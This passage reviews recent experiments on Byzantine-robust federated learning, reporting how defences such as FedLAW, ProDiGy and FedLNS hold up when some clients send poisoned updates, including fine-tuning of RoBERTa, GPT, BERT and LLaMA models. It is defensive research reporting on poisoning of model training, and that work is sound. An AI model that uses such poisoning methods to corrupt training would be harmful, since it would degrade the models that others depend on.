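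Other recent experiments show no common failure threshold. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) tests its method, FedLAW, on CIFAR-100. With moderately different data and flipped labels, FedLAW's accuracy fell from 42.3% to 37.5% as the malicious fraction rose from 10% to 40%, while some other defences dropped to about 1%, the level of random guessing among 100 classes. With more extreme differences and a reversed-gradient attack, FedLAW also deteriorated when 30–40% of clients were malicious. In *ProDiGy* (2025), with three malicious clients out of ten, several rules with mixing and momentum kept a worst-case accuracy of about 80% on CIFAR-10 when clients had identically distributed data, but momentum no longer helped consistently when the data differed.

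*A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) measures how much honest clients' gradients differ during training. With six Byzantine clients and very uneven data from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, its weighted losses kept these differences smaller than other methods did. Such measurements cover only the models reached during one training run.

There is less evidence for language models. *Byzantine-Resilient Zero-Order Optimization for Communication-Efficient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) fine-tunes RoBERTa-large on two text-classification tasks and finds that differences between clients' data have little effect on its method under several attacks. Fine-tuning starts from a model that already handles language well, so honest clients' updates may differ less than they would when training from scratch.

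*FedLNS* (2026) tests models from the GPT, BERT and LLaMA families with up to 40% malicious clients and data that differs between clients. Its defence compares each update with a bank of stored signatures. With 40% malicious clients, delaying screening until the bank covered more cases lowered the GPT model's perplexity on WikiText from 1,920 to 1,699. Both values are very poor, since a perplexity of 1,699 is roughly equivalent to choosing each word at random from 1,699 options. Both also come from the first ten rounds after screening began, which is too early to reveal a lasting error floor. No published experiment appears to estimate G and B for a large language model or find the corrupted fraction at which its training fails.
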